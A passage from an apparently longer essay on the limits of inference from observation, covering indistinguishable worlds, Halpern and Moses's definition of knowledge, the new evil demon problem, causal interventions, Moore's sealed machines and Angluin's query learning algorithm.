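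Vafa and colleagues also examined which assumptions a trained model had picked up. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further on a small set of examples to give the force on each planet, the forces it predicted followed a law that wasn't Newton's and made no physical sense. That law changed with the sample of solar systems.

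Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a different result by changing what they built into the network. They gave it continuous coordinates, so that it treated nearby points as similar from the start, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. With a long stretch of an orbit as input, the network learned to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler had done. When they restricted the input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Isaac Newton had.

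Both methods can predict an orbit, so the designers' assumptions determined which one the network used. Liu and colleagues stress that these assumptions are simple and general, and don't include the law of gravity. But they took the idea of looking only at recent positions from Newtonian mechanics, where a planet's next position depends only on its last two if the time steps are short enough. Much like the foreman's 99 per cent, that assumption rests on earlier observations, which physicists made long before anyone trained the network.

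### Three frames of a falling apple

People have long argued about how much a superintelligence with a good prior could learn from a little data. The argument began with *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story with a moral. In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and the stars start to flicker in a pattern that encodes a grid of about four million bits. Another grid arrives every ten years. By spending a decade on each one, the people discover the physics of the world the grids come from, and the fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expected.

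Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very poorly. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame. General relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps ranked below Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky argues from how much information a few frames could contain. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. A webcam frame can contain millions of bits, while the equations of general relativity are short. So neither the bit count nor the centuries humans needed is a reason to think a few frames couldn't be enough. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the reasoner considers.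 But even a tiny correlation carries some information, and an ideal reasoner would use all of it.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied that most of those bits are about the wrong things. He grants that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from the first few frames, including that there are solid objects, that they exist in three dimensions, and that they can accelerate. Further frames soon add very little, because frame 21 of a steady fall contains almost nothing that the first 20 didn't.

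Many laws fit the same frames. The apple would fall in the same way if the camera were on a spaceship with constant acceleration, or if the ground exerted a constant pull on everything. Even if masses do attract each other, the force might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square, and a video of a short fall is too imprecise to show the difference. Two apples falling side by side attract each other so weakly that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. They don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton.

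titotal had also played a trick on his readers. He had invited them to work out general relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. This is an indistinguishability argument with a real example, because a world without either theory had produced the very pictures that were supposed to reveal them.

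A supporter of Yudkowsky can answer that pictures can favour a law without proving it. Real apples depend on chemistry, which depends on deeper physics, so a simplicity prior might favour a short set of deep laws that eventually produces apples over a long program that draws one. The spaceship may even be a clue, since Einstein started from the idea that gravity and steady acceleration feel the same in a closed room. titotal replies that a simulation can contain apples with any properties its programmers like, and that they would have little reason to program general relativity into a scene with one apple.

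Frames of the falling apple that fit two laws equally well can't change the odds between them, so this exchange is about the prior. Whether general relativity starts with a much lower probability than a rule such as "things fall with constant acceleration" depends on how long each takes to describe, which depends on the reference machine. A reasoner familiar with curved geometry might find Einstein's theory quite simple, but more frames wouldn't show that it was right to do so.

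Much of the disagreement also comes from two readings of the claim. titotal argues, it seems correctly, that a superintelligence would not give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, or general relativity a decent one after even fewer. He acknowledges that Yudkowsky might have meant only that it would think of general relativity. This is much easier to defend, since Solomonoff's prior gives general relativity some weight before any observation, but then seeing the apple contributes little. Yudkowsky himself mentions that Bernhard Riemann had no evidence that space was curved when he worked out the geometry that Einstein later used.

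The two theories do predict slightly different falls. Near the Earth's surface, the corrections from general relativity are roughly one part in a billion. For a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, far smaller than the millimetre a webcam pixel might cover. Astronomers distinguished between the theories using other evidence, including a slight drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun. titotal adds that a real AI system would have far more evidence than a few frames of video.

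## Does what a reasoner knows depend only on what it has observed?

A reasoner that has seen six greens gives the same answer about button 7 whether it has box A or box B. If it has box A and says "green", it is right. The function argument doesn't prove that the reasoner fails to know its answer is true, because two people can give the same answer when only one of them knows it is true.

Getting from "no policy can respond differently" to "no one can know" requires the further premise that knowledge supervenes on the local state, meaning that two reasoners in the same local state must know exactly the same things. Computer scientists usually build this premise into their definitions, but many philosophers reject it.

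### From the same state to the same knowledge

Halpern and Moses place two requirements on any account of what an agent knows. The agent's knowledge must depend only on its local history, meaning the information it started with and the events it has observed since, and whatever it knows must be true.

Together, these requirements imply that the reasoner can't know the colour of button 7. Suppose a reasoner with box A knows that button 7 gives green. A reasoner with box B that has seen the same six greens has the same local history, so it must also know that button 7 gives green. But button 7 gives red in box B, and nobody can know something false. So the reasoner with box A doesn't know that button 7 gives green.

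The argument works for any fact $\varphi$. Let $s(r)$ be the agent's local state in run $r$, and let $K\varphi$ mean that the agent knows $\varphi$. If $s(r) = s(r')$, then

$$K\varphi \text{ in } r \;\Rightarrow\; K\varphi \text{ in } r' \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi \text{ in } r'.$$

An agent can therefore know a fact only if the fact holds in every run of the system in which the agent has the same local state. Halpern and Moses's definition adds that the agent knows every fact that meets this condition.

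Someone who thinks the reasoner with box A could know the answer has to deny that knowledge depends only on local history, deny that whatever is known is true, or leave box B out of the runs that count. Hardly anyone takes the second option, so the debate is mostly about what knowledge depends on and which runs count.

Halpern and Moses define a computer's knowledge as everything that follows from its complete history, but they don't claim this is the one correct meaning of "know". For some purposes, they suggest, an engineer might say that a computer knows only the facts stored in a particular part of its memory. Their broader definition suits impossibility proofs because a computer that can't do a task with everything that follows from its complete history can't do the task at all.

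### Six seconds of silence

What an agent knows by this definition depends on which runs are possible, as with the four agents in a line. Suppose a watchman inspects a warehouse shortly before midnight. If he finds a fire, he sends the owner a message at exactly midnight. The owner has an accurate clock, and at six seconds past midnight she has received nothing.

If every message arrives within five seconds, she knows that he didn't send one, because it would have reached her by now. There is no run in which he sent a message and she is still waiting. If messages can take any length of time, there is such a run, and she can't tell whether a message is on its way.

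Goren and Moses also consider senders that may fail. If the watchman may have fallen asleep, the owner can conclude from silence only that the watchman found no fire or is asleep. That can still be useful. In some computer systems, the rules allow a default decision whenever a computer has failed, so the others don't need to know whether a silent computer failed or had nothing to report.

| What the system allows | What the owner knows after six seconds of silence |
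|---|---|
| Messages arrive within five seconds, and the watchman stays awake | He found no fire |
| Messages arrive within five seconds, but the watchman may fall asleep | He found no fire, or he fell asleep |
| Messages may take any length of time | Nothing about whether he found a fire |

The owner's local state is the same in every row. Her clock shows six seconds past midnight, and she has no messages. What she knows therefore depends partly on the network and the watchman, and she may have no information about either.

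Suppose two owners are in this local state. One has a network that delivers every message within five seconds, the other has a network with no such limit, and neither can tell which kind she has. An engineer who models each network separately will conclude that only the owner with the fast network knows there was no fire. An engineer who puts both networks into one system will conclude that neither owner knows, because each could be waiting for a slow message. An owner's local state therefore determines what she knows only after someone has chosen the set of runs.

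Halpern and Moses mention the extreme case of an agent whose view is the same at every moment of every run, so that it observes nothing. By their definition, it still knows every fact that holds throughout the system. If the system contains only runs with fast networks, this agent knows that the network is fast. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, similarly points out that any prior knowledge an agent relies on when it observes or predicts something is already part of the set of histories that the modeller allows. There may be good grounds for choosing that set, as there were for the foreman's figure of 99 per cent, but they don't come from the six seconds of silence.

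Wolpert thinks definitions like this, under which even Moses's light switch can count as knowing something, attribute knowledge too freely. He proposes that an agent must also be able to answer questions correctly about what it knows. This requirement makes knowledge harder to have, so it doesn't help a reasoner that can't answer a question about button 7 correctly for both boxes.

An agent that reasons from too small a set of runs may never discover its mistake. Suppose the watchman can now send a message at any time, he doesn't write the time on it, and some messages take ten seconds. The owner believes that no message takes more than five. A message that took ten seconds looks to her just like one that he sent five seconds later and took five. Halpern and Moses call beliefs like hers "internally knowledge consistent", which means that no agent in the system will ever receive information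 that contradicts them. Such beliefs may be safe to act on for many purposes, but they can still be false.

### The new evil demon

Philosophers usually discuss the supervenience of knowledge with a more drastic example. René Descartes imagined a demon that gives its victim false experiences. Suppose that Hannah is looking at her hands in daylight. Dina has no hands or body, but all her life a demon has given her exactly the same experiences and apparent memories as Hannah. Both believe that they have hands. They are in the same local state, so they would give the same answer to any question about their hands.

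Descartes asked how someone in Hannah's position could know that she wasn't in Dina's. In 1983, Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used this kind of case to ask instead whether Dina's beliefs are any less justified than Hannah's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, the case was first a problem for reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman had set out in 1979. In Goldman's original version, a person's belief is justified only if it comes from a process that is reliable in that person's environment. Forming beliefs from experience is unreliable in Dina's environment, so the theory implies that her beliefs are unjustified. But she has reasoned as carefully as Hannah from the same experiences, and most philosophers who have discussed the case think she is just as justified.

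Internalists accept this verdict and explain it by saying that justification depends only on what goes on in a person's mind. *The demon that makes us go mental* (Egeland, 2018) defends a version called mentalism, which holds that a person's justification is fully determined by their non-factive mental states. A non-factive state is one that a person can be in whether or not things are as they seem. Seeming to see a hand is non-factive, whereas seeing a hand is factive because nobody can see a hand that isn't there. Hannah and Dina share all their non-factive states, so mentalism implies that they have the same justification. Ralph Wedgwood has argued that the demon case counts against every form of externalism, the view that justification depends partly on something other than what goes on in a person's mind.

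Mentalism is a claim about what justification supervenes on, and it doesn't imply that knowledge supervenes on the same things. Internalists agree that Dina doesn't know she has hands, because she has none. They can also say that Hannah does know, because her justified belief is true and isn't true by luck. Justified beliefs can be false, so the argument about boxes A and B doesn't produce a contradiction when "is justified in believing" replaces "knows". To conclude that Hannah doesn't know, an internalist must add that knowledge requires grounds that rule out every possibility of error. Fallibilists, who include most philosophers today, reject that requirement.

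Critics of internalism reply that Dina has an excuse for her beliefs but no justification. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle is blameless, yet she has still done something she shouldn't have. Madison's *On justifications and excuses* critically assesses this reply, which at least two papers in one collection on the problem had made. Robert Audi's work brings out one difficulty with it, which is that a brainwashed person may be blameless too. Dina's beliefs seem to have more in their favour than a brainwashed person's, because they are a sensible response to her experiences.

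The demon case may favour internalists less clearly than they suppose. *Three Forms of Internalism and the New Evil Demon Problem* (2012) argues that the case is also a problem for the two most prominent forms of internalism, and that nearly all internalists accept one of them.

### A dependable connection to the world

Goldman revised his theory more than once to deal with Dina. In 1986 he proposed that to justify a belief, a process must be reliable in "normal worlds", where most people's general beliefs about the actual world are true. Dina takes her visual experience at face value, which is reliable in normal worlds, so her beliefs count as justified. But clairvoyance isn't reliable in normal worlds, so it could never justify a belief, even in a world where it was as reliable as eyesight.

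Two years later, Goldman distinguished two kinds of justification. Hannah's beliefs are strongly justified because her processes are reliable, while Dina's are weakly justified because she is blameless, although her processes are unreliable. Laurence BonJour objected that this doesn't capture people's original judgement that Dina is at least as justified as Hannah, because it gives Dina only a lesser kind of justification.

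Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer instead question whether anyone like Dina is possible. They hold that the content of a person's thoughts depends partly on what that person has dealt with. Someone who has never had contact with hands can't think about hands as Hannah does, so a lifelong victim of the demon wouldn't have Hannah's beliefs. However, as Juan Comesaña had noted, the problem returns if the demon takes over later. Suppose it begins to deceive Dina the day after her thirtieth birthday. By then she has had plenty of time to acquire ordinary thoughts about hands, and her beliefs that day seem no less justified than they were the day before.

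These disputes are about Dina's justification. Reliabilists can explain Hannah's knowledge more easily, because her eyes work and give her accurate information in her environment. On their view, she doesn't also have to show that her eyes work.

Robert Nozick's 1981 tracking theory makes knowledge depend on the world in another way. Under this theory, Hannah knows that she has hands if it is true, she believes it, she wouldn't believe it if it were false, and she would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. To test the third condition, Nozick considers the possibilities most like the actual world in which she has no hands. In those, she would probably have lost them through an accident or illness, and she would have noticed. A world with a demon is too remote to matter, so Hannah knows that she has hands.

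But Hannah doesn't know that there is no demon deceiving her, because if there were one, she would still believe there wasn't. So she knows that she has hands, and can deduce from this that she isn't a handless victim of a demon, but she doesn't know the conclusion of her deduction. Nozick accepted this result, but most philosophers think people can extend their knowledge by deducing things from what they know.

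Saul Kripke gave an example that makes the result look worse. A man drives through a district full of fake barns and happens to look at one of the few real ones, which is red. Nobody there can paint a fake barn red. If there weren't a red barn in front of him, he wouldn't believe that there was, so by Nozick's test he knows that he sees a red barn. But if there weren't a barn in front of him, there might be a white fake, and he would still believe he saw a barn, so by the same test he doesn't know that he sees a barn.

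Reliabilism and tracking can also disagree about the six greens. Suppose that the factory makes only boxes like A, and that the reasoner always assumes the untested buttons will match the tested ones. This method is reliable for boxes from that factory, so a reliabilist can say that the reasoner knows button 7 gives green. A follower of Nozick asks what the reasoner would believe if button 7 gave red. It would probably have seen the same six greens and would still believe that button 7 gives green, so it doesn't know. The reasoner also doesn't know by Halpern and Moses's definition, which requires only that the system include a box with one odd button, while Nozick's test depends on that box being very similar to the real one.

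### Possibilities that people ignore

In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) tries to avoid both scepticism and fallibilism. He points out that it sounds contradictory to say that someone knows a thing but hasn't eliminated every possibility of being wrong. Yet people can easily imagine hallucinations and conspiracies that they can't eliminate, so if knowledge had to be infallible in the strictest sense, they would know almost nothing.

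Lewis's solution depends on the word "every". Someone who says that every glass is empty, so it's time for another round, is ignoring most of the world's glasses. Lewis says that a person knows something if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except for those that the speakers are properly ignoring. The evidence fails to eliminate a possibility if the person's whole perceptual experience and memory would be the same in it as they actually are. This is very close to having the same local state. Lewis's definition is therefore much like Halpern and Moses's, except that the set of runs changes from one conversation to another.

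Lewis gives rules for which possibilities people may ignore. They may never ignore the actual situation, so they can't know anything false. They also may not ignore a possibility that the person in question believes in, or should believe in, strongly enough, and a weaker belief is enough when a mistake would be disastrous. A jury can ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, but perhaps not if the victim's worst enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.

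If a reasoner may not ignore one possibility, they also may not ignore others that closely resemble it. Lewis uses this rule to explain why people with lottery tickets don't know that they will lose, however long the odds. Nobody may ignore the possibility that will actually happen, in which a particular ticket wins. The possibility that any other ticket wins is just like it, so ticket holders may not ignore the possibility that their own ticket wins.

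But people may usually assume that perception and memory are working and that a sample is representative. So in ordinary conversation it is true to say that Hannah knows she has hands. Lewis grants that she can never eliminate the possibility of a perfect hallucination, but she and others can ignore it. Likewise, a reasoner with box A might count as knowing what button 7 gives, if the people discussing the reasoner may treat the six greens as a representative sample. A reasoner with box B can't count as knowing this, because the exception at button 7 is part of the actual situation.

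Lewis's most controversial rule is that people can't be ignoring a possibility if they are paying attention to it. Under this rule, when someone brings up the demon, it stops being true to say that Hannah knows she has hands. It becomes true again once the conversation moves on. A fallibilist will object that talking about a demon can't have this effect, and that the definition should exclude possibilities people could properly have ignored, even if they are now discussing them. Lewis calls this a standoff. His rule is meant to explain why sceptical arguments seem irresistible, and someone who finds them easy to resist doesn't need that explanation.

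A more serious problem for Lewis comes from his own rule about resemblance. Every uneliminated possibility strikingly resembles the actual situation, because the person has the same evidence in both. If this resemblance counted, nobody could ignore Dina's situation, and the sceptic would be right. Lewis says it doesn't count, but he admits that this exception looks ad hoc and that he doesn't know how to reformulate the rule to avoid it. He can preserve Hannah's knowledge only by stipulating that people may ignore a possibility that is indistinguishable from the actual one.

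Lihoreau criticizes Lewis's theory as a recipe for "ignorance-based knowledge", since it seems to let people know things without appropriate evidence, just by ignoring the alternatives. Lewis also suggested that people keep what they know in separate compartments, which was supposed to make his theory more realistic about human thinkers. In *Compartmentalized Knowledge*, Spectre (2018) argues that this suggestion forces Lewis to give up one of two central claims, either that bringing up the demon threatens everyday knowledge or that people can know a thing only if it is true in every relevant possibility.

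### Evidence that only Hannah has

John McDowell and Timothy Williamson deny that Hannah and Dina have the same evidence. Hannah sees that she has hands, while Dina only seems to see this. McDowell thinks that Hannah's experience itself gives her access to the fact, so her grounds for belief are better than any Dina could have. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what the person knows. Hannah knows that she has hands, so this fact is part of her evidence but not Dina's. Both accept that Dina can't tell that anything is wrong.

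A sceptic might argue that, since the two experiences are indistinguishable, Hannah's grounds can't be better than Dina's. McDowell wants to block that inference. Dennis (2014), in *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge*, argues that McDowell can do so only if he accepts what Duncan Pritchard calls epistemological disjunctivism. On this view, when Hannah sees her hands, she has grounds that guarantee they are there, and she can become aware of those grounds just by reflecting.

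This leads to what Pritchard calls the distinguishability problem. If Hannah can find out by reflection that she has grounds that guarantee hands, she can apparently work out that she isn't in Dina's situation. She could then tell the two situations apart, but McDowell's argument began by granting that she can't. Pritchard has an answer, but Dennis argues that it is incompatible with the conclusion McDowell wants. According to Dennis, McDowell must either deny that the experiences are indistinguishable or give up the claim that perception can provide grounds that nothing could defeat.

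Williamson can avoid this difficulty because he doesn't think that people always know what their evidence is. Dina mistakenly thinks that her evidence includes the fact that she has hands. He also argues that evidence can differ between situations that a person can't tell apart. Imagine a row of 3,001 baths. The coldest is at 10 degrees, the hottest is at 40, and each is a hundredth of a degree warmer than the one before. Hannah can't tell any bath from its neighbours by touch. If baths she can't tell apart always gave her exactly the same evidence, she would have the same evidence about the first bath as about the second, the same about the second as about the third, and so on to the end of the row. Touch would then give her the same evidence about the coldest bath as about the hottest, which is absurd.

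The argument works because failure to discriminate isn't transitive. A reasoner can fail to distinguish each pair of neighbours in a row but still distinguish the two ends, as with the boxes that showed red at slightly different rates. Sameness of local state, however, is transitive, so if Hannah's local state differs between the two ends of the row, at least one pair of neighbouring baths must put her in different states, even though she doesn't notice. A policy could in principle respond to that difference, and a person with more training might learn to.

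So an indistinguishability proof doesn't apply to people just because they can't tell two things apart. A novice may be unable to distinguish two wines that an expert identifies at once, although the same chemicals reach both their tongues. Williamson's argument doesn't affect the proof about boxes A and B, or the comparison of Hannah with Dina, because the local states in those cases match exactly.

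Halpern and Moses also show that, under their definition, an agent that doesn't know a fact always knows that it doesn't know it. If the fact is false in some run with the agent's present local state, the agent lacks the knowledge in every run with that state, and so by the definition it knows that it lacks it. Williamson rejects this consequence. Dina doesn't know that she has hands, but she hardly seems to know that she doesn't know it, since she is sure that she does. Williamson treats the two situations as asymmetric. Dina can't rule out being in Hannah's situation, but Hannah knows that she has hands and so can rule out being in Dina's. Under Halpern and Moses's definition, neither can rule out the other's situation if the system includes both, because they have the same local state.

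Nico Silins raises one objection to Williamson. If people should match their confidence to their evidence, then on Williamson's view Hannah should be more confident than Dina that she has hands. That seems odd, because the two have had the same experiences and reasoned from them in the same way.

One way to soften the disagreement is to allow more than one kind of evidence. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) argues that radically different things must be able to serve as evidence, because people can have justified beliefs about such varied topics and in such varied circumstances. A fact that Hannah sees might then justify her belief, while something quite different justifies Dina's.

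### What knowing doesn't change

If Goldman, McDowell or Williamson is right, Hannah knows that she has hands even though Dina is in the same local state. The function argument alone therefore doesn't prove that no one can know. That conclusion also requires that knowledge depend only on the local state and that the set of runs include Dina's situation. The claim that no policy is right in both situations doesn't require any theory of knowledge.

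Suppose someone asks Hannah and Dina whether a demon is deceiving them. They are equally likely to say "no", so their chances of being right add up to 1, as with boxes A and B. If Hannah adds that she knows because she can see her hands, Dina is just as likely to add the same thing. Williamson can say that Hannah has more evidence, but the extra evidence makes no difference to what she says or does, because the example assumes that she and Dina are equally likely to give any response.

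This is a problem for any rule that tells people to act on what they know. Williamson and other philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know. Hannah follows this rule when she says that she has hands, and Dina breaks it with the same words. A policy that stopped Dina from breaking the rule would also keep Hannah silent, just as the bank's cash machine had to turn Alice away although she had plenty of money. Likewise, in Silins's example, no policy can make Hannah more confident than Dina.

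Externalists can reply that a rule may set the right standard even if nobody can be certain of meeting it. For example, the rule that doctors should give patients drugs that help them is a good one, even though a careful doctor will sometimes break it unknowingly. But a designer who needs a guarantee can't rely on such a rule. In the coordinated attack problem, a general may be right to trust a messenger who gets through, but calling this trust "knowledge" wouldn't give the generals a protocol that works every time.

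Hannah also can't prove to a doubter that she isn't in Dina's situation. Dina could offer any argument Hannah offers, so a doubter who hears only their arguments can't tell which one is right. Many externalists accept this, because they think knowing something doesn't require being able to prove it. The warehouse owner with the fast network may know that there was no fire, but her insurer doesn't have to believe her. The insurer can ask for records of how long past messages took, which would differ between the fast network and the slow one.

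Lewis accepts something similar about juries. Jurors have to decide how strongly to believe the defendant is guilty and whether to convict. He says these decisions matter more to them than whether anyone can truly say that they know the defendant is guilty.

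## Can a reasoner escape by running its own tests?

A reasoner that has seen six greens can press button 7 to find out what colour it gives. It can then be right every time, whether it has box A or box B.

The function argument still holds, but its premise that both worlds give the reasoner the same observations is now false.

A self-generated test is an action a reasoner chooses to help it tell apart the worlds it is considering. It works only if those worlds respond differently to the same action. If two boxes differ only in how they respond to button 7, the reasoner's local state is the same with either box until it presses that button, so it can't choose a test to suit the box it has.

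### One policy or every policy

Boxes A and B are equivalent under the policy of pressing buttons 1 to 6, but not under a policy that also presses button 7. Boxes A and C are equivalent under every policy, because no button makes their lamps differ.

To state this exactly, let a history $h$ be a list of actions and observations, $a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2$ and so on up to $a_n, o_n$, and let $h_{<t}$ be the part before step $t$. The probability of the history under policy $\pi$ in world $w$ is

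$$P^{\pi}_{w}(h) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}) \times \prod_{t=1}^{n} w(o_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t).$$

The first product contains the reasoner's choices and is the same in every world. Only the second product, which contains the world's responses, can differ between worlds. Two worlds are equivalent under $\pi$ if $P^{\pi}_{w}(h)$ is the same in both for every history $h$, and equivalent under every policy if this holds for every $\pi$.

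Testing one policy is enough to establish the stronger relation, equivalence under every policy. A reasoner that presses buttons at random, with some chance of pressing each button at each step, could produce any history. If two worlds give the same probabilities under that policy, their response probabilities must match after every history, whatever policy led to it. Random pressing would separate A from B within ten presses about 65 per cent of the time, but it would never separate A from C.

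"Every policy" covers only the actions available to the reasoner. If someone gave it a screwdriver, it could open the box and look for the odd part.

### Cause and effect

Statisticians meet the same distinction when they try to tell causes from effects. Imagine a sealed machine with two dials, X and Y. Each dial's readings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. When either dial happens to read 2, the other reads 1.2 on average.

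In one world, X drives Y. The machine sets X at random and then sets Y to $0.6X + E$, where $E$ is independent noise with a variance of 0.64. In the other world, Y drives X, and the machine sets X to $0.6Y + E'$, with noise of the same size. Both worlds give the pair of readings the same probability density:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{1}{1.6\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{x^2 - 1.2xy + y^2}{1.28}\right).$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves this formula unchanged, so even a million readings would give no evidence about which dial drives the other. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives a general method for converting any such model into one that fits the same data with the causal direction reversed.

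The reasoner can break the tie by setting dial X to 2. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) describes such an intervention as fixing one variable and cutting off everything that normally influences it, while leaving its own effects in place. If X drives Y, the average of Y becomes 1.2. If Y drives X, the intervention overrides Y's influence on X, and the average of Y stays at 0.

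Seven trials of this kind bring each error rate down to about 4 per cent. The reasoner can also strengthen the test by setting X to 10 instead of 2. If the same rule still holds so far from the usual readings, the two averages for Y are then 6 and 0, and a single trial gives the wrong answer about once in 2,300 times.

A hidden part of the machine may instead drive both dials. Mooij and colleagues mention that countries with more breeding storks also have more human births. Few people think that either causes the other, and an obvious explanation is that larger countries have more of both. If a hidden part drives both dials, turning X does nothing to Y, just as when Y drives X. To distinguish these two cases, the reasoner also needs to turn Y.

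| World | Average of Y after turning X to 2 | Average of X after turning Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 1.2 | 0 |
| Y drives X | 0 | 1.2 |
| A hidden part drives both | 0 | 0 |

Neither test would reveal some differences. Mooij and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the probabilities, any model in which Y depends on X and many hidden influences can be replaced by one in which Y depends on X and a single source of noise. The two models make the same predictions when the dials run freely and when someone turns either of them. Like boxes A and C, they are equivalent under every policy for a reasoner that can only read and turn the dials.

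The tests also depend on the reasoner having done what it meant to do. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) opens with a dialogue about two quantities, A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar tries it, and Sofia takes the result as proof that she was right, but Omar concludes that he hadn't carried out the intervention.

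Omar's reply has merit unless he has independent evidence that his action set B and disturbed nothing else. Someone who turns dial X while leaning on the part that moves Y will see Y change even if X has no effect on it. If Omar judges whether an action "set B" only by whether the result fits his theory, no result can count against the theory.

Without an intervention, a reasoner has to rely on extra assumptions about how causes work. If an effect is a curved function of its cause plus independent noise, the data usually fit that pattern in only one direction. Mooij and colleagues tested methods that use such assumptions on 100 real pairs of variables, including altitude and temperature at weather stations. One of the best methods picked the right direction about 63 per cent of the time, plus or minus 10 points, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They say a statistically significant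 conclusion would need more data. The assumption can't help with the two dials, because a straight line with bell-curved noise fits equally well in both directions.

### For each method, or for all of them

A reasoner can't prove that a ten-button box has no red button by pressing only nine buttons. Whichever nine it tries, the tenth could be the only one that gives red. But every faulty box fails at least one possible test, because pressing a button that gives red reveals the fault.

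The two claims differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". Write $m$ for a method of testing and $(w, w')$ for a pair of worlds:

$$\forall m\ \exists (w, w'):\ m \text{ cannot separate } w \text{ from } w'$$

$$\exists (w, w')\ \forall m:\ m \text{ cannot separate } w \text{ from } w'$$

The weaker claim, on the first line, is that each method has some pair that defeats it, though different methods may fail on different pairs. The stronger claim, on the second line, is that one pair defeats every method. Boxes A and C make the stronger claim true for button presses. With nine presses and the ten possible boxes that have one red button, only the weaker claim is true. A box-maker who knows which nine buttons the reasoner will press can always hide a red under the tenth, so the reasoner can benefit from keeping its choice secret.

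The halting problem also produces a limit of the weaker kind. For every program H that tries to predict whether other programs stop, there is a program D that H gets wrong. But some other program gets D right, because either a program that always answers "it stops" or one that always answers "it runs for ever" must be correct about D.

### Moore's sealed machines

In his 1956 work on sealed machines, Edward Moore proved that after any finite set of experiments on a machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results, although some further experiment could tell them from the original.

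It is easy to construct a rival machine that matches the original in every experiment run so far. If no experiment used more than 1,000 presses, a copy with a counter inside could behave like the original for 1,000 presses and then show the wrong colour at press 1,001. One more press would expose this copy, but another copy could wait until press 1,002. The experimenter can eliminate any particular rival, but there will always be others.

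Each of these copies needs more internal states than the last, because it has to count further. An experimenter who knows that the machine has at most $n$ states can therefore finish in principle, by trying every series of up to $2n - 1$ presses and resetting the machine before each one. In practice this may take far too long. A lock with two buttons and a lamp that turns green only after the right series of 40 presses needs just 42 states, but it has about 1.1 trillion possible codes. Trying them all at one code per second would take 35,000 years. If the maker chose the code at random, intelligence doesn't shorten the search, because each wrong code gives the same red lamp and rules out only itself.

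Moore also proved that testing a machine can destroy the information that the experimenter wants. The experimenter in this case has a complete description of the machine and needs to find out only which state it started in. There are machines in which some experiment can separate any two starting states, yet no single experiment can always identify the starting state. A machine with four states and two buttons is enough:

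| State | Lamp | State after pressing left | State after pressing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | On | 2 | 2 |

If the lamp is on, the machine is in state 4. If it is off, the experimenter has to press a button. Pressing left separates state 1 from state 2, because only state 1 of the two turns the lamp on. But it also sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, with the lamp on in both cases. Pressing right separates 1 from 3 but merges 1 with 2. Whichever button the experimenter presses first, two possible starting states merge, and no later press can show which of them the machine started in.

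With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, the experimenter could press left on one and right on the other, and always identify that state from the lamps. With a single copy, the experimenter can still learn the machine's present state by pressing left once and comparing the lamp before and after. If the lamp was off and then came on, for example, the machine is now in state 4, but the experimenter will never know whether it began in state 1 or state 3.

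### A teacher with counterexamples

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed how a learner can identify a sealed machine quickly with the help of a teacher. The learner can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, it resets the machine, presses a series of buttons of its choice and looks at the lamp. In an equivalence query, it shows the teacher a complete model of the machine. The teacher either confirms the model or supplies a counterexample, a series of presses for which the model gives the wrong colour.

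The learner keeps one list of series of presses that lead to different states and another of follow-up presses that reveal the differences. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* include an example that works like a box with a lamp and two buttons, a and b. Pressing a has no effect. The lamp is green when the number of b presses leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 4, and red otherwise.

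1. The lamp is red at the start, after a and after b, so the learner proposes a model with a single state in which the lamp is always red. The teacher replies with the counterexample bbb, which gives green.

2. The learner looks for the point in bbb where its model goes wrong. The model treats the state after b as the starting state. But pressing bb from the start gives red, whereas pressing bb after b gives green. These must be two different states.

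3. The learner proposes a model with two states, in which a second b leads back to the start and the lamp is still always red. The teacher gives bbb again. This time the mistake is that the model treats the state after bb as the starting state. One more b gives green after bb but red from the start, so the learner adds a third state.

4. While working out where each button leads, the learner finds by itself that the state after bbb is new, because the lamp is green there. A fourth b gives a state that passes every test like the starting state. The learner proposes four states in a circle, and the teacher confirms the model.

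Each counterexample gives the learner at least one new state. The learner can't add more states than the machine really has, because two series that lead to the same real state would give the same results in every test. It therefore needs at most $m$ equivalence queries for a machine that needs $m$ states. If there are $k$ buttons and the longest counterexample has $n$ presses, the number of membership queries is at most about

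$$m \log_2 n + m^2(1 + k).$$

The logarithm appears because the learner can find the mistake in a counterexample by repeatedly halving the section where the mistake could be. For a machine with 100 states, two buttons and counterexamples of up to 1,000 presses, the total is about 31,000 membership queries.

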